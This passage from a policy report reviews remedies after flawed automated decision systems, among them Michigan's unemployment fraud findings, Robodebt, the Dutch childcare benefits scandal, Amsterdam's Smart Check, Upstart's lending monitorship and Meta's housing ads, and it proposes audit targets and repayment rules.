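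The agency refunded $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed finding. The average is probably low because the agency had not yet collected from many of the people it accused. MIRS News Service reported that the money came partly from the unemployment trust fund and partly from the fund that holds penalties and interest. The refunds therefore came largely from money the agency had collected, and cost it little more.

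They also didn't cover indirect losses. Carr describes people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt. According to Bridge Michigan, a class action over these harms took nearly nine years, went to the state's supreme court twice, and ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people. The settlement averaged $6,250 per person before legal fees and reached only about 8% of the 40,000 people Carr counts as wrongly accused.

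The agency has since had trouble with the opposite error. Bridge Michigan reports that a December 2023 audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. A correction plan should therefore track false approvals too, or the next audit may push the agency back towards false accusations.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government had budgeted as a saving, ran for more than four years. It checked the income that benefit recipients had reported against their tax records. The tax office held annual totals, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual total evenly across the year's fortnights.

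Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then has no income and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging their income over the year gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight. They appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though they reported everything correctly.

Anyone could have found this fault by checking a few cases by hand, and many people did. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept it until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the royal commission heard officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Australia's administrative appeals tribunal overturned averaged debts in individual cases, but the government didn't appeal those rulings and the tribunal didn't publish most of its first-stage decisions, so each ruling helped one person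 without stopping the scheme.

The Robodebt scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A class action began at about the same time. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The government also cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging. News reports value the settlement at A$1.2 billion to A$1.8 billion because they include cancelled debts, so an auditor who tracks a remedy should record the cash returned separately from the debts cancelled.

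The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. According to SBS, the report also contained new evidence that senior officials had misused their legal powers, which led the claimants' lawyers to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

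Altogether, the government has agreed to return about A$1.78 for every dollar it took, but the last part came ten years after the scheme began. Claimants got that part because an inquiry with access to nearly a million documents established what officials had known. A re-review can't supply that evidence, so an auditor who finds internal warnings about a system should ask the deployer in writing to preserve them.

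### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office's benefits branch wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the branch used nationality and concluded in July 2020 that the branch had broken privacy law and discriminated against parents. The branch should have deleted records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that the branch also used nationality when deciding which families to investigate.

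The authority only had to show that the branch had used information it had no right to use, not how many accusations were false. An auditor can show this from a list of inputs. But the UK model for benefit advances referred more foreign nationals even though nationality was reportedly not one of its risk factors, so a correction needs to both delete the improper input and measure outcomes again.

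The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It added a €3.7 million fine in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to the Associated Press (2022). A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one part of the state to another, and none of it goes to the parents.

Parents' compensation came through a separate scheme. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and those with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment. These assessments are slow because they require reconstructing years of lost income, debt and family upheaval. Australia avoided that work in 2020 by cancelling every debt based on averaged income, but it then had to settle a second case over the harm.

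The fines didn't show whether the tax office's selection methods were now fair. In August 2025 the authority asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). An order in 2021 to test all such tools by a fixed date could have produced test results years earlier.

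### Why Amsterdam stopped itself

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for picking out welfare applications that needed further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city described its bias analysis and promised to decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

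Amsterdam's tests showed bias, so the city revised the model before trying it on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city dropped the system. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the commentator's blog The Digital Speaker, says the original bias was against migrants and men. If so, the revision replaced one bias with another, and only a second test on new cases could reveal it.

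Stopping was easier for Amsterdam because it had announced a decision point in advance, was still running a pilot, and had not collected years of money that it would have to return. The city also lost little by dropping the model, since officials found in the pilot that it was neither fair nor effective. Amsterdam's example supports testing a system before anyone's budget depends on it, but it doesn't show whether the city would have dropped a biased model that saved a lot of money.

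### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an American lending platform whose AI model uses applicants' education, among other things, to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model.

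Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no input that clearly acted as a stand-in for race or sex, but it did find a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. It also found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models instead of that alternative.

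Upstart accepted most of the monitor's advice. It now tests for unequal effects before every model update and looks for a fairer model whenever a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. Because of the cost, it plans to use its newest search method to narrow approval gaps only when that ratio falls below 80%.

The parties could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Their agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020) called for alternatives that maintain the model's predictiveness, which is open to interpretation. If the current model scores 80 for accuracy, give or take 0.5, and a fairer one scores 79.7, the monitor would accept the fairer model because its score lies within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart would compare the two models directly. If both were tested on the same applicants, it might find that the fairer one is worse by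 0.3, give or take 0.1, and reject it.

Upstart has a reasonable statistical point, because a direct comparison can detect a small but real difference. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter to the business. It warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one exactly, and that testing could become "window-dressing". It also acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

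The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. It had produced four public reports and better testing, but the monitor had no power to impose its main recommendation.

An insurer could have the same argument with an auditor, with more money at stake. The two sides should agree on the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone searches for a fairer model. They should measure accuracy against re-reviewed claims, because the insurer's past decisions include its wrongful denials. Savings from wrongful denials shouldn't count as a business need.

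### Meta's housing ads

Unlike Upstart's agreement, Meta's set numerical targets that a court could enforce. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that showed housing ads to users unequally by race and sex. Meta settled without admitting liability and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also had to build a system to reduce the differences, according to the US Department of Justice's page on the case. The Washington Times (2022) reported that if the government judged the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and Meta would face the lawsuit.

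The targets use a measure called variance. For sex, it is:

variance = ½ × (difference in men's share + difference in women's share)

The variance compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views by the eligible audience. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience's views but 60% of an ad's views, the variance is 10%. Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for a certain percentage of its housing ads and below 5% for a smaller percentage.

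Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the targets, which rose in three stages, and the results for May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 views:

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
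| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. But Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the government approved, worked from totals Meta supplied for each ad. Although it could recalculate the percentages and test parts of the process on invented users, it couldn't check the totals against individual users' records.

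For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of identical ads, including 18 pairs for measuring differences by race. They switched the new system on for one ad in each pair by labelling that ad as a housing ad. In all 18 pairs, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The comparison makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is, because the researchers couldn't see the true eligible audience and estimated it from the ads on which the system was running.

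Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which had no legally binding targets. In a test with one ad and three audiences, Black users accounted for 60–65% of the ad's views without the system. Their share fell to 43–44% when the ad was labeled as a housing ad, but only to 55–60% when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. Although the test was small, this is some of the best evidence here that a binding target makes a difference.

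The targets also had weaknesses that Imana and colleagues identified:

- They counted views, not people. Meta could satisfy the measure by showing an ad to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times.
- Each ad counted equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the views, so Meta could in principle have met an 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected.
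- Nothing stopped Meta from evening out the shares by showing ads to fewer people. On average, the new system cut the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%.

The researchers don't show that Meta deliberately left out large ads. They also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design, and equal treatment didn't require it.

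### Write a target that can't be met by refusing more people

Meta's targets for housing ads work like limits on the gap in denial rates between groups, because nobody is entitled to see an ad. An insurer could meet such a limit by refusing more people. A target for denials should instead cap the false denial rate in every group, for example at 5% within a year and 3% within two. It should count claims or people. If it gave every type of treatment equal weight, an insurer could meet it by complying on many rare treatments while failing on the few that most patients need.

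The target also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the cap on false denials is 5% and reviewers examine 400 valid claims from a group. If the insurer passes with 20 false denials, its true rate could easily be 7%. If it has to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%, it passes only with about 11 or fewer. The second rule gives the insurer a reason to pay for a larger sample, because a system whose true rate is below 5% is more likely to pass when reviewers examine more claims.

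A deadline works better when the agreement specifies what happens if the deployer misses it. A benefit agency, for example, could have to stop using the model to flag people in the affected group until it passes a new audit. Meta's obligations were due to expire on 27 June 2026, whether or not it still used algorithms to deliver housing ads. An order about denials should instead last as long as the deployer uses the system.

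Each repeat audit should use new decisions and begin with the faults found in the last one. FTI's review of UnitedHealth found nine regulatory audits where the company's corrective action was missing or incomplete. An auditor can prevent this by recording a named person, a date and a test for each fault, and closing the entry only when the test passes.

### Repay everyone, and more than the claim

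The invented insurer from earlier in the report expected to gain $4,250 from wrongly refusing a $5,000 claim when 10% of people appealed. Successful appeals reversed 8% of its false denials, so 92% stood. Now suppose a re-review finds some of those and the insurer has to repay them:

new gain = $4,250 − (share of standing false denials found × 92% × repayment)

| Share found | Repays $5,000 | Repays $6,000 | Repays $10,000 |
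|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,250 | $4,250 | $4,250 |
| 50% | $1,950 | $1,490 | −$350 |
| 90% | $110 | −$718 | −$4,030 |
| 100% | −$350 | −$1,270 | −$4,950 |

If the insurer repays only the claim, the re-review has to find more than 92% of the standing false denials to remove the gain. Reviewers who miss one in ten would leave the insurer with a small gain. Doubling the repayment removes the gain even if reviewers find only half of the false denials. WISeR's clawback is much weaker because it takes back only the vendor's fee.

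An insurer that earns 5% a year on the money it holds would make about 20% in four years, which would roughly offset the 20% penalty in the $6,000 column. A late repayment therefore needs interest as well as a penalty. Robodebt's interest came to about 15% of the money repaid.

Checking every refusal can be affordable. At $150 per file, re-reviewing all 3,333 of this insurer's refusals would cost about $500,000. If 1,000 of them were wrong, that could return $4.6 million to claimants. Where most decisions are wrong, it may be better to reverse them all. In Michigan, cancelling every finding made by computer alone would have cleared about six innocent people for each correct finding cancelled. At this insurer, 70% of refusals are correct, so cancelling all of them would be hard to defend, and reviewers should decide each case.

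In health care, many patients who are wrongly refused coverage never get the treatment, so they have no bill to refund. If 60% go without treatment, an insurer that reimburses only bills keeps 60% of what it saved. The order should make the insurer give up the whole saving. Patients who can still benefit should get the treatment, and the rest of the money could compensate those for whom it is too late.

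### Pay for correct decisions

A deployer that repays past claimants will still have a reason to refuse valid claims if its contracts and budgets stay the same. It could pay its vendor a flat fee for each case, minus a deduction for every error that reviewers find in a random sample. The deduction has to be larger than the vendor's gain from an error divided by the share of cases reviewed. If refusing a claim unread saves the vendor $10 and reviewers check 5% of cases, the deduction must exceed $200. It should also apply to false approvals, or the vendor could avoid it by approving everything.

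Public agencies need an equivalent rule for their budgets. A government shouldn't count money from refusals or recovered debts as a saving until an independent re-review has confirmed a sample of those decisions. Australia expected to recover A$1.76 billion through Robodebt, according to The New Daily (2025). If the treasury had first required a re-review of even a few hundred averaged debts, officials would have had to explain the errors before spending the money.
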